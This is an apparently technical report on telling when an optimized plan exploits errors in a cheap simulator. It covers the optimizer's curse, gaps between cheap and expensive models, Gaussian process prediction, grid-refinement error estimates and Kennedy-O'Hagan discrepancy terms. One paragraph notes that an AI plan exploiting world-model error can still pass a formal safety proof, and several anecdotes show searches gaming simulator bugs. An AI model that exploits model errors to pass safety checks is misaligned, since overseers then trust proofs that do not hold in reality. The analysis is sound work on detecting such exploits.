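# Disagreement between cheap and expensive simulators as a sign that a plan exploits model error

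## Fidelity levels and how a search comes to exploit a model

Engineers often choose a design or a controller by computer search. A program proposes candidates, a simulator predicts how well each would perform, and the candidate with the highest predicted score wins. A candidate may be a wing shape, a robot's walking controller, a policy that maps situations to actions, or a fixed sequence of actions. This report calls all of these *plans*. No simulator is completely accurate, so a plan can win because the simulator overestimates its performance. One check is to run the winner through a second, more expensive simulator, meaning one that takes more computation. If the plan scores 10 in the cheap simulator and 6 in the expensive one, some of the 10 probably came from an error in the cheap simulator and would not carry over to the real world.

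### Scores and fidelity levels

A simulator computes how a system would behave under a plan, and a scoring rule turns that behaviour into one number. In evolutionary robotics, a field in which programs breed robot bodies and controllers over many generations, researchers call this rule a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the distance a legged robot walks before it falls. The program copies the robots that travelled farthest, varies the copies at random, scores them and repeats. It selects robots only by their score, without checking whether a real robot could have moved that way.

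Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, put the number of fitness evaluations in an evolutionary search in the millions, which is why they want simulators to be as fast as possible. On one machine, a million runs would take about 114 years at an hour each, but less than three hours at a hundredth of a second each. Researchers therefore simplify their simulators. The same group's tools include a two-dimensional simulator for wheeled robots that models only kinematics (positions and speeds, without masses or forces), as well as full physics engines for legged robots.

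Other fields have built similar hierarchies of models, and *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes many of them. Each *fidelity level* is one of several models of the same system, usually ranked by how much computation they need and how accurate they are supposed to be.

| System | Cheaper level | More expensive level |
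|---|---|---|
| Any system on a spatial grid | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
| Turbulent flow | Equations averaged over time | Equations resolved down to the smallest eddies |
| Aircraft structures | Linearized equations | Full nonlinear equations |
| Climate | A few atmospheric effects | Coupled atmosphere and ocean |
| Robots | Planar kinematics | Rigid bodies with forces and ground contact |
| Any iterative solver | Stops early | Runs to a tight tolerance |

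A fidelity level can also be a statistical model fitted to past runs of the expensive simulator, or a neural network that predicts the system's next state.

Peherstorfer and colleagues define a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy that the task requires, so whether a model counts as high-fidelity depends on the task. In their survey, the time-averaged turbulence equations are the lowest-fidelity model for studying turbulence and the highest-fidelity model in a hierarchy that aircraft designers often use.

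A model that predicts better is not always safer to search in. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural-network simulators of a four-legged robot, then ran the policies in a separate physics simulator. Eighteen copies of a published network, each fine-tuned on data from that physics simulator, all predicted better than the original at both one and eight steps ahead. The original produced policies that walked, but thirteen of the fine-tuned copies produced policies that failed. The study used one robot with one gait, a hand-built physics model and no hardware, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, a model's error on recorded motions is an average over those motions, and a search will try motions that were not recorded.

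### Why the winner's score tends to be too high

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots commonly "explode". The joints break, the main body shoots off at high speed, and the robot covers a great distance.

Many physics engines represent a joint as a constraint, a condition that two body parts stay attached, and at every time step a numerical solver computes the forces needed to hold them together. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes an engine of this type with an added stabilization term. Such terms push parts back together after they drift apart. If a controller jerks the limbs hard enough, the parts can separate by more than the solver can correct in one step. The corrective forces then become very large and throw the body across the floor with energy that no motor supplied. Because the fitness function rewards distance travelled, this robot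 outscores every robot that walks, and its descendants fill the next generation.

Some notation makes the general point. Let c(x) be the score that the cheap model gives to plan x, and r(x) the plan's true value, meaning the score it would earn in reality. (Where chance affects the outcome, read both as averages over many runs.) Then

$$c(x) = r(x) + [c(x) - r(x)].$$

The bracketed term is the cheap model's error on x. A search that maximizes the left side maximizes the sum on the right, where a unit of error raises the score as much as a unit of merit. An *exploit* is a plan whose high score comes from error rather than merit.

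Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Suppose every option is truly worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 with three options, about 2.0 with thirty, and about 4.9 with a million.

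Real differences between the options shrink the effect. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, published in 2007, show the expected disappointment with three options falling to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Error most affects which plan wins late in a search, when the surviving plans are all about equally good.

Independent random error is the mild case, though. The errors of a simulator have structure, and a search can climb them. If jerking a limb a little harder gains a little spurious speed, each generation can build on the last, just as it would with a real improvement in gait. Lehman and colleagues collected several such histories. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimming creatures in the 1990s, first used a simple integration method that was adequate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. Evolution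 arrived at creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly and so drew free energy from the errors. (Exploding joints were less of a danger to him: he used a method that describes a limb by its joint angles, which leaves a joint no way to come apart.)

In another of their cases, Nick Cheney and his co-workers evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots that evolved had only a few cells, so the search had in effect lowered the simulator's fidelity. With the larger time step, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision, and the force that then pushed them out drove the robots along.

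After one error in a model is fixed, a search may exploit another. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best arrangement the search found put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model and ran the search again, but the new best arrangement violated a different physical law.

These are anecdotes that researchers submitted because they were surprising, so they don't show how often exploits occur. For learned simulators, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, "will inevitably discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies" of its simulator. Measurements are more mixed. When Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis ran the best controller from simulation on a physical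 four-legged robot, its fitness changed by more than 100%. Their remedy, the transferability approach, uses a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator reproduces accurately.

By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. It suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 or slightly more, as the paper had expected because its value estimate is biased upward by construction. The paper found no sign that a planner combining gradient steps with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone, although the purely gradient-based planner was the most over-optimistic at longer horizons.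 Exploitation therefore depends not only on optimization pressure but also on how long a plan can benefit from a model error before real observations correct it.

An inflated score does not always lead to a bad choice. If the cheap model adds 4 to every plan's score, all the scores are wrong but the best plan still wins. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking, and calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The paper considers the set of all policies, including those that act differently at different times. It proves that two models that do not rank this set identically must reverse at least one pair, unless one of the models rates all policies equal. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the reversal may be tiny and a search may never come near that pair. The paper also defines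 a relaxed version of exploitability that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which no larger reversal can occur.

The same problem affects attempts to prove an AI system's plan safe before anyone acts on it. In the framework of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a verifier guarantees that the system meets its specification "with respect to the world model", a mathematical description of the system's environment. As *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) also stresses, such a proof applies only to the model, so a plan that exploits an error in the model can still have a valid safety proof.

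### The gap between two levels

Now add the expensive model, and let h(x) be its score for plan x. The *gap* is

$$g(x) = c(x) - h(x),$$

and a positive gap means that the cheap model rates the plan higher than the expensive one does. What the engineer wants to know is the cheap model's error, c(x) − r(x). Subtracting h(x) and adding it back gives

$$c(x) - r(x) = [c(x) - h(x)] + [h(x) - r(x)].$$

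The first bracket is the gap, which anyone with both simulators can compute by running each once. The second is the expensive model's error, which can't be computed without r(x). Getting r(x) means carrying out the plan in reality, and people build simulators largely to avoid doing that with unvetted plans.

Suppose a robot controller covers 10 metres in the cheap simulator but 6 in the expensive one, which takes finer time steps and keeps the joints together. The real robot slips a little and covers 5. Then c = 10, h = 6 and r = 5, and the identity gives 5 = 4 + 1. The gap between the simulators accounts for 4 metres of the cheap simulator's 5-metre error, so an engineer who saw it would have good reason to distrust the controller.

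If the expensive simulator has the same faulty joint solver, the controller covers 10 metres there too, while the real robot still covers 5. With c = 10, h = 10 and r = 5, the identity becomes 5 = 0 + 5. The cheap model's error is unchanged, but the gap between the simulators is zero because they share that error and it cancels in the subtraction.

An engineer who has only c and h cannot distinguish the second case from one in which both models are right and the robot really covers 10 metres. This also limits a promise common in the multi-fidelity literature. The methods that Peherstorfer and colleagues survey use cheap models for speed and return to the expensive one to guarantee a result as accurate as if they had used only the expensive model. That guarantee deals with the first bracket but does not reduce the second.

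### Predicting the gap with a Gaussian process

Each expensive run measures the gap at one plan. A search may consider millions of plans but make only twenty expensive runs, so the gap at the remaining plans has to be predicted, usually with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For each plan, it gives a normal distribution for the unknown gap, with a mean (the best guess) and a variance (how uncertain the guess is).

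The user specifies two things in advance. The mean function gives the expected value at each plan before any data come in, and for a gap the simplest choice is zero everywhere. The kernel, or covariance function, fixes how strongly the values at any two plans vary together. Garnett, in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*, illustrates it with the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}|x - x'|^2\right),$$

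under which the correlation between two values is 1 at distance zero, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. Plans close together have similar values, and plans far apart have almost nothing to do with each other. The kernel's scale sets what counts as "far".

Garnett gives a formula for what a single observation does to the prediction elsewhere. Let μ and σ be the prior mean and standard deviation at some plan, ρ the correlation between that plan and the observed one, and z the number of standard deviations by which the observation differed from its own expected value. The new mean and standard deviation are

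$$\mu + \sigma\rho z \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the prior for the gap has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 at every plan, and an expensive run then reveals a gap of 4 at one of them, so z = 2. The prediction at that plan is now 4 with no uncertainty. At distance 1 it is about 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. At distance 3 it is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 2.00. This is nearly the same as the prior, because the correlation at that distance is so close to zero that the observation carries almost no information. Adding more observations makes the arithmetic longer but doesn't change this behaviour.

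A predicted gap of 0.04 at distance 3 is therefore not evidence that the two models agree there. Nobody has compared them at that distance, and only the standard deviation shows this. Anyone who reads the mean without the variance will mistake unexplored plans for safe ones, and a search that moves away from familiar plans will reach such plans.

The formula for the new standard deviation contains ρ but not z, so a huge gap and a negligible one reduce the uncertainty nearby by the same amount, unless the user re-estimates the kernel's settings after seeing the gap. The method also depends on smoothness. In the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, Gramacy calls Gaussian processes nearly unbeatable where outputs vary fairly smoothly with inputs and noise is low. But if a joint holds at one motor torque and breaks at a slightly higher one, the gap jumps from almost nothing to something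 huge between neighbouring plans. If all the expensive runs use torques below the breaking point, a smooth kernel will predict a small gap above it too.

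## What a gap between two models does and does not show

An engineer who sees a robot controller cover 10 metres in the cheap simulator and 6 in the expensive one may conclude that it exploits an error in the cheap simulator. This may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the two numbers alone. The conclusion also needs these premises:

1. Both scores measure the same quantity.
2. The gap would appear again if the engineer reran both simulators.
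3. The gap is larger for this controller than for ordinary ones.
4. The error lies mainly in the cheap simulator.
5. The controller would not have won the search without the error.

If the two models' scores measure the same quantity and the gap between them is repeatable, at least one model must be wrong by at least half the gap. This is because the gap equals the cheap model's error minus the expensive model's, so the sizes of the two errors must add up to at least the size of the gap. If the scores differ by 4 metres, for example, at least one model is wrong by 2 metres or more, but the gap alone doesn't show which one.

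### Other causes of a gap

Two simulators can give different scores even when both predict the motion perfectly, because the scores may measure different things. For example, one may measure distance to the robot's front foot and the other to its centre of mass, or one run may last ten seconds and the other twelve. Peherstorfer and colleagues require a cheap model to approximate the same output as the expensive one, but two programs from different developers may not meet that requirement.

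*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared cheap and expensive simulators of automated driving. To make the results comparable, it used the same score definitions and units in both, and for one of its two driving systems it included a pilot study to check that the simulated paths lined up. Even so, the simulators gave the same verdict (failure or no failure) on only 78.5% of the test scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other.

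Noise is another possible cause, since a simulator can score the same plan differently on different runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several common simulators of vehicles and robots vary even with a fixed random seed, partly because they run processes concurrently. Software testers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined flakiness in two open-source driving simulators. According to *Two is Better Than One* (2023), they found it to be common, and serious enough to change the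 results of randomized testing.

Suppose each simulator's score for the controller varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres, so a gap of 4 metres is less than two standard deviations from zero. Averaging nine runs of each simulator reduces the gap's standard deviation to about 0.7 metres. The search picked this controller for its high score in the cheap simulator, and part of that score was probably luck. Rerunning the controller there with fresh seeds takes little compute and removes the lucky part from the gap.

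A constant offset, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, also produces a repeatable gap. An engineer who runs only the winner in the expensive simulator can't distinguish it from an exploit. It takes some expensive runs on ordinary plans as well, perhaps drawn at random or from an early generation of the search, to see whether the winner's gap stands out. (A discrepancy term, a statistical model of the gap across plans, can estimate the offset from those runs.)

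A cheap model with a large offset can still be very useful. One of the methods in the survey by Peherstorfer and colleagues estimates the average expensive score over some population of inputs. It averages h over a small sample of n inputs, then corrects that average with cheap runs on the same n inputs and on a much larger sample of N:

$$\bar h_n + \alpha\,(\bar c_N - \bar c_n).$$

An offset raises both cheap averages equally, so it cancels. With the best choice of α and of the sample sizes, the variance of this estimate, relative to spending the same budget on expensive runs alone, is

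$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{w\rho^2}\right)^2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores and w is the cost of a cheap run divided by the cost of an expensive one. For a correlation of 0.95 and a cost ratio of 1/100 this comes to about 0.17. Adding 4 metres, or 400, to every cheap score changes neither ρ nor w, so the saving stays the same.

Finally, the expensive simulator may be the faulty one. Suppose its contact solver makes the robot's feet catch on the floor, so it predicts h = 6 metres, while the cheap simulator predicts c = 10 and the real robot covers r = 10. The gap is still 4 metres, but the cheap simulator's error is zero and the expensive simulator's error is −4.

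Peherstorfer and colleagues point out in their conclusion that almost all existing multi-fidelity methods treat the expensive model as the truth, as *SimFusion* does, so most aren't designed to detect errors in it. A third simulator can at least expose the problem. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system along the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The paper lists flakiness, simulator bugs and poor synchronization between the simulator and the testing program as possible causes of such conflicts, and adds that developers who use an off-the-shelf simulator can rarely debug it. The agreement between Donkey and BeamNG is some evidence that the Udacity result is wrong, but only if those two simulators didn't go wrong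 for the same reason.

### Size, sign and rank

Even a genuine error in the cheap model may do no harm to the choice of plan. Suppose the engineer has run four controllers in both simulators:

| Controller | Cheap score c | Expensive score h | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 9 | −4 |

A wins in the cheap simulator. B has the largest gap, but A beats B in both simulators, so B's gap doesn't mislead anyone who is choosing between those two. C's gap is only 1, and yet C overtakes A in the expensive simulator. Since h = c − g, this kind of reversal happens exactly when

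$$g(A) - g(C) > c(A) - c(C).$$

Here the gaps differ by 3 and the cheap scores by only 2. When the leading scores are close, as they tend to be late in a search, a small difference between gaps can change the winner. Whether a gap matters to the choice of plan therefore depends on the rival plans' gaps and on the lead in the cheap scores. An expensive run on A alone can't show whether A was the wrong choice, although it shows that the engineer should expect less than 10 metres.

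The sign of the gap matters because a search in the cheap simulator hides the plans that the simulator underrates. Controller D is the best in the expensive simulator, but its cheap score is so low that the search will discard it before anyone tests it there. The plans that do reach the expensive simulator were selected for their high cheap scores, so their gaps will tend to be positive because of the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described. Only an unusually large positive gap on a winning plan suggests that the search exploited a systematic fault in the cheap simulator.

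Whether a positive or negative gap is worse depends on the purpose of the search. When the search chooses a design, a positive gap is more dangerous because someone may build the plan, whereas a negative gap only makes the engineer miss a good one. Safety testers have the opposite concern. *SimFusion* searches for traffic scenarios in which the automated car fails. A failure that occurs only in the cheap simulator wastes testing time, but Sorokin and colleagues consider it more serious that the search may miss a failure that occurs only in the expensive one.

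It is not clear whether the cheap simulators more often missed failures or produced spurious ones. According to the text, missed failures were much more common, but precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that spurious ones were. For the system labelled Autoware in the footnote, the figures imply about 14 failures in the cheap simulator only, and about 8 in the expensive simulator only, for every failure in both. The footnote also seems to swap the two driving systems, since its Autoware figures imply 62.3% agreement and the text gives 78.5%. These inconsistencies don't affect the overall agreement rates, but which kind of disagreement was more common needs to be checked against the raw data.

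### What the gap adds once h(x) is in hand

An engineer who has computed h(x) could score the plan with it and ignore c(x). Why look at the difference between them?

Take the simplest model of the errors. Each score equals r(x) plus an independent, normally distributed private error. The variance is 1 for the cheap model and 0.25 for the expensive one, it is the same for every plan, and the engineer knows both figures. (If the models also share an error, the argument still works, with r(x) plus the shared error in place of r(x).) The best way to combine the scores is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The weights are 1 and 4, so the combined score is

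$$m = \frac{c + 4h}{5}.$$

Now compare a plan that scores 3 in the cheap model and 1 in the expensive one with a plan that scores 1.4 in both. The combined score is 1.4 for each. Many people would trust the plan with matching scores more, but under these assumptions they have no reason to. The likelihood of the two scores, for a given true value r, depends on the sum of squared errors divided by their variances, and that sum rearranges to

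$$(c-r)^2 + \frac{(h-r)^2}{0.25} = 5(r-m)^2 + 0.8\,g^2.$$

Only the first term on the right contains the true value r, and that term depends on the scores only through m. The gap term is the same for every possible r, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities of different values of r. The two plans therefore have the same posterior distribution (the distribution for r given the scores), whatever the engineer believed about r beforehand, as long as those beliefs were the same for both plans. If the engineer had no prior opinion, both posteriors have mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.45. If the prior had mean 0 and variance 1, both have mean 1.17 and standard deviation 0.41.

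This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to penalize gaps. The combined score can be written in two other ways:

$$m = c - 0.8\,g = h + 0.2\,g.$$

Subtracting 0.8 times the gap from the cheap score is a sensible correction, and it gives the same result as the weighted average. In this setting, a cheap score above h is weak evidence that the plan's true value is also above h, so the best estimate is h plus a fifth of the gap. Subtracting anything from h because the gap is positive would therefore be a mistake.

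A gap of 2 is somewhat surprising here, at about 1.8 standard deviations. The assumption of a constant, known variance rules out in advance an explanation that an engineer might normally consider, which is that the models are less accurate for this plan than for others.

### When the size of the errors varies between plans

The assumption is usually poor for simulators. A physics engine may predict slow walking well but violent jerking badly. Suppose 95% of plans lie in a region where the private errors have standard deviations of 0.3 for the cheap simulator and 0.1 for the expensive one, and the other 5% lie in a bad region where the standard deviations are 3 and 1. The engineer can't tell from the plan itself which region it is in.

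The gap now has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32, in the good region and about 3.2 in the bad one. A gap of 1 is more than three standard deviations from the mean in the good region but less than one in the bad region, where it is about 14 times as likely. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 14 gives odds of about 0.74 to 1, so the probability that the plan lies in the bad region rises from 5% to about 43%. A gap of 0.2 would instead lower the probability from 5% to about 0.6%, and a gap of 2 would make the bad region practically certain.

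What does this do to the estimate of r? In both regions the weights come out at 0.1 for the cheap score and 0.9 for the expensive one, so the combined score doesn't depend on the region. Its standard error does: it is about 0.09 in the good region and 0.95 in the bad one. If the engineer has a prior for r, the larger error also pulls the estimate further back towards the prior mean. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two plans with the same combined score of 2:

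| Cheap score c | Expensive score h | Gap g | Probability of the bad region | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 1.98 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 1.97 |
| 2.90 | 1.90 | 1.0 | 58% | 1.44 |

These probabilities are higher than the ones above because a combined score as far from zero as 2 is more likely when errors are large. The plan with the larger gap now has a clearly lower expected value, and the difference in h accounts for very little of that shortfall. This is the case in which a penalty on the gap makes sense.

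The example depends on both models getting worse in the same places. If only the cheap model got worse, and the expensive model's error kept a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, a gap of 1 would still raise the probability of the bad region to about 44%. But the standard error of the combined score would be 0.095 in the good region and 0.100 in the bad one, so the engineer would learn something about the cheap model and almost nothing about the plan. Once h(x) is available, the gap is a useful warning only to the extent that error in the cheap model predicts error in the expensive one. That seems plausible where both models use similar solvers and fast contact is hard for both to simulate. It is less plausible where the developers built the expensive model specifically to handle cases the cheap one gets wrong.

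In a related method, weather forecasters run an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same day, and use the spread between them to estimate the likely error. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) explains that the spread predicts only the expected size of the error, so the correlation between spread and actual error stays below 1 even for a perfect ensemble. The same applies to the two regions above, where a plan in the bad region may have an accurate score by chance.

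The relationship between spread and error also depends on uncertainty varying from case to case. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found that, in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, error tended to rise more steeply with spread over land than over ocean. The paper notes that this is consistent with near-surface temperature variability, which changes more from case to case over land. Ocean forecasts are closer to the constant-variance example, in which there is little change in uncertainty for the spread to reflect.

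Two simulators of unequal quality make a poor ensemble, though. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) explains that the theory equates spread with error by assuming that the members are exchangeable with the truth, so that the real weather could pass for one more member. A cheap and an expensive simulator aren't even exchangeable with each other. With only two members, the spread is also a very rough estimate.

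### Grid refinement, where the gap measures the expensive model's own error

In one common setting the engineer can do better than this, because theory fixes how the two models' errors are related. Suppose both models solve the same equations and differ only in their grids. A solver divides space into cells, and the *discretization error* is the difference between its answer and the exact solution of the equations. When the cells are small enough, this error usually shrinks as a power of the cell width Δ:

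$$f(\Delta) = v + A\Delta^p.$$

Here f(Δ) is the score computed on that grid, v is the score under the exact solution, A is a constant, and p is the *order* of the method. If the coarse grid's cells are q times as wide as the fine grid's, the coarse error is q^p times the fine error. The gap is the difference between the two errors, so

$$g = (q^p - 1)(h - v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = h - \frac{g}{q^p - 1}.$$

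*Richardson extrapolation* estimates a fine grid's error from the gap between its result and a coarse grid's. It dates to L. F. Richardson's 1911 paper on the stresses in a masonry dam. Suppose the coarse grid gives 1.08 and the fine grid 1.02, with a refinement ratio of 2 and an order of accuracy of 2. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by 2² − 1 = 3 gives an error of 0.02 for the fine grid, so the exact solution scores 1.00.

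If the order is in doubt, it can be estimated by adding a third grid. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, computes the fraction of the incoming air's pressure that an engine inlet recovers. Three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The first change is 3.45 times the second, and since 2 to the power 1.79 is 3.45, the observed order is 1.79, compared with 2 in theory. The tutorial suggests stretched grid cells, shock waves and turbulence modelling among the likely reasons for the difference. Extrapolating with the observed order gives 0.97130.

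Engineers tend to be wary of reporting the extrapolated value as the answer. In *Perspective*, a 1994 paper, Patrick Roache proposed the *grid convergence index*, which uses the same formula to put an error band around the fine-grid result instead. The half-width of the band is

$$F\,\frac{|g|}{q^p - 1},$$

where F is a safety factor, and most reports divide by the fine-grid result to give a percentage. Roache wanted results from any refinement to be comparable with those from doubling the grid under a second-order method. In that standard case, with q = 2, p = 2 and a safety factor of 3, the half-width is simply the gap. The example above would give 1.02 ± 0.06.

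Sources differ on when a smaller safety factor is acceptable. The NPARC Alliance recommends 3 for two grids and 1.25 for three or more. Bect, Zio and colleagues (2021), in *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty*, give a stricter version of Roache's advice, which is to use 3 unless theory supplies the order and someone has checked that the grids are fine enough for the power law to hold. They tested the factor of 3 on 54 versions of a bending beam for which a formula gives the exact solution. In every version, the band contained the exact displacement at all four points tested along the beam. The best of the Gaussian process models they tried did equally well with bands between 23% and 62% as wide, but many of the others gave bands that were too narrow to trust or too wide to be useful.

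The formula also shows why the raw gap can mislead. If the coarse grid's cells had been only 1.1 times as wide, its error would have been 0.0242 and the gap 0.0042, about a fifth of the fine grid's error of 0.02. Two models that are nearly the same will give nearly the same score however wrong they are. With two grids, the engineer can correct for this because q and p are known. For two simulators built on different principles, nobody has an equivalent of q and p, so nobody can calculate the error from the gap in the same way.

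The power law can fail even on grids. *Evaluating Uncertainties in CFD Simulations of Patient-Specific Aorta Models* (2023) notes that the extrapolation requires each refinement to move the result in the same direction by a smaller step. In *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), which simulates a chemical reactor, one output changed by 0.0013 between the coarse and medium grids but by 0.0020 between the medium and fine grids, so the paper treats its extrapolated value as qualitative. Lockard, at NASA, cites a 1998 review that found steady-flow calculations often need a grid error as small as 0.1% before the expected order appears.

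The extrapolation used in grid refinement also applies to time steps, so in principle an engineer could use it on a walking robot in a physics engine. But if a joint flies apart at one time step and holds at a shorter one, the error doesn't follow a power law, as the formula requires. The formula may therefore fail for the plans that most need an error estimate, although a large difference between the results at two time steps would still be a good reason for suspicion.

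Grid error also complicates comparisons between simulators that differ in other ways. *A second order scheme for a Robin boundary condition* (2018) warns that the grid error remaining after refinement can be as large as the difference between two methods, which makes comparing them pointless. *Mixing of miscible liquids* (2026) estimates a grid uncertainty of 2.39% in a stirrer's computed power consumption. If a faster model of the same stirrer predicted 2% more power, grid error alone could explain the difference.

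Even when Richardson extrapolation works, it leads to the exact solution of equations that may not describe the world correctly. The beam study by Bect and colleagues uses linear elasticity, in which a beam always springs back. A real beam bends permanently under too heavy a load, and for such a load, refining the grid would only bring the computed displacement closer to the wrong value. Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, note that modellers often neglect friction or treat it as constant. They estimate the resulting error by comparing predictions with measurements, for example from 100 drop tests of a suspension system similar to aircraft landing gear.

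Suppose the scores of 1.08 and 1.02 came from a robot simulation whose equations assume more grip than the real floor provides, and that the real robot scores 0.70. The fine grid's score is then too high by 0.32. Grid error accounts for 0.02 of that, and the gap between the two scores correctly reveals this part. The other 0.30 comes from the equations and would remain on an infinitely fine grid.

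## Discrepancy terms in the style of Kennedy and O'Hagan

Two simulators built on different principles have no known order of accuracy or refinement ratio, so an engineer has to estimate from runs how their scores are related. The usual tool is a discrepancy term, and most versions go back to two papers by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan. The equations in the two papers look almost alike, but one paper's discrepancy term describes the difference between two simulators, and the other's describes the difference between a simulator and reality.

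### Code to code and code to reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, considered a code that can run at several levels of sophistication, such as the two versions of an oil reservoir simulator in their example. For two levels, their model is

$$h(x) = \rho\,c(x) + \delta(x),$$

where ρ is a constant scale factor and δ(x) is the discrepancy term. The gap is then g(x) = (1 − ρ)c(x) − δ(x). If ρ is 1, the gap is simply −δ(x), so a negative δ means that the cheap simulator flatters the plan.

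A year later, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, turned to the relation between a code and the physical system it describes. Their examples were a radiation release at Tomsk, in Siberia, and a simulated nuclear accident. Later papers usually write the model as

$$y(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta_r(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here y(x) is a measurement of the real system, η is the code's output and ε is measurement noise. The literature writes δ for both discrepancy terms, so the subscript r, for reality, distinguishes them here. The engineer chooses x, but θ stands for *calibration parameters*, physical constants that the code needs but nobody can measure directly. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) gives thermal conductivity as an example. For a walking robot, θ might be the grip of the floor. *Computer experiments and discrepancy*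 (Chkrebtii, 2018) also multiplies η by a scale factor ρ, which makes the two models look even more alike.

The robot controller described earlier covers 10 metres in both simulators, because they share a faulty joint solver, but 5 metres in reality. With ρ at 1, the code-to-code model gives δ = 0 for this controller, and further runs of the expensive simulator on similar controllers would make the engineer more confident of that zero. A single real trial would give δ_r = −5 in the code-to-reality model, apart from measurement noise. The algebra does not explain this difference. Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, corrects simple codes with the same kind of Gaussian process whether the sparse data come from physical experiments or from a more complex code. The correction can reveal an error shared by both codes only when the data come from experiments.

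Real measurements also have errors. Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, consider one case where the model is wrong and another where the model is right but the sensors are biased. The extra term has the same mathematical form in both cases, but an engineer who wants to predict reality should keep it if it represents a fault in the model and remove it if it represents a fault in the sensors. If the real robot covered 10 metres and a faulty tracker recorded 5, the data alone would look the same as in the example above.

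### Fitting and prediction

To fit the code-to-code model, the engineer scores many plans in the cheap simulator and a few of them in the expensive one. For any trial value of ρ, each shared plan gives one observed value of the discrepancy, h − ρc. The engineer then chooses ρ and the mean, variance and length scale of δ to make the observed values most probable. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, derived a closed-form expression for the scale factor ρ, so it can be found without a numerical search.

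The prediction for a new plan uses the standard Gaussian process formulas. Let d be the list of observed discrepancies, μ the prior mean of δ, K the matrix of covariances between the plans that both simulators have scored, and k(x) the list of covariances between those plans and the new one. The predicted mean and variance of the discrepancy are

$$m(x) = \mu + k(x)^\top K^{-1}(d - \mu), \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1}k(x).$$

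The predicted score from the expensive simulator is ρc(x) + m(x), with variance v(x). If even the cheap simulator is too slow to run on every candidate, a second Gaussian process predicts c(x), and ρ² times the variance of that prediction is added to v(x).

With more than two levels, each level has its own scale factor and discrepancy term and builds on the level below. Le Gratiet and Josselin Garnier showed in 2014 that the levels can be fitted one after another, according to *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2022). This avoids inverting one very large matrix, and it gives the same predictions as a joint fit provided that every plan scored at one level is also scored at the level below.

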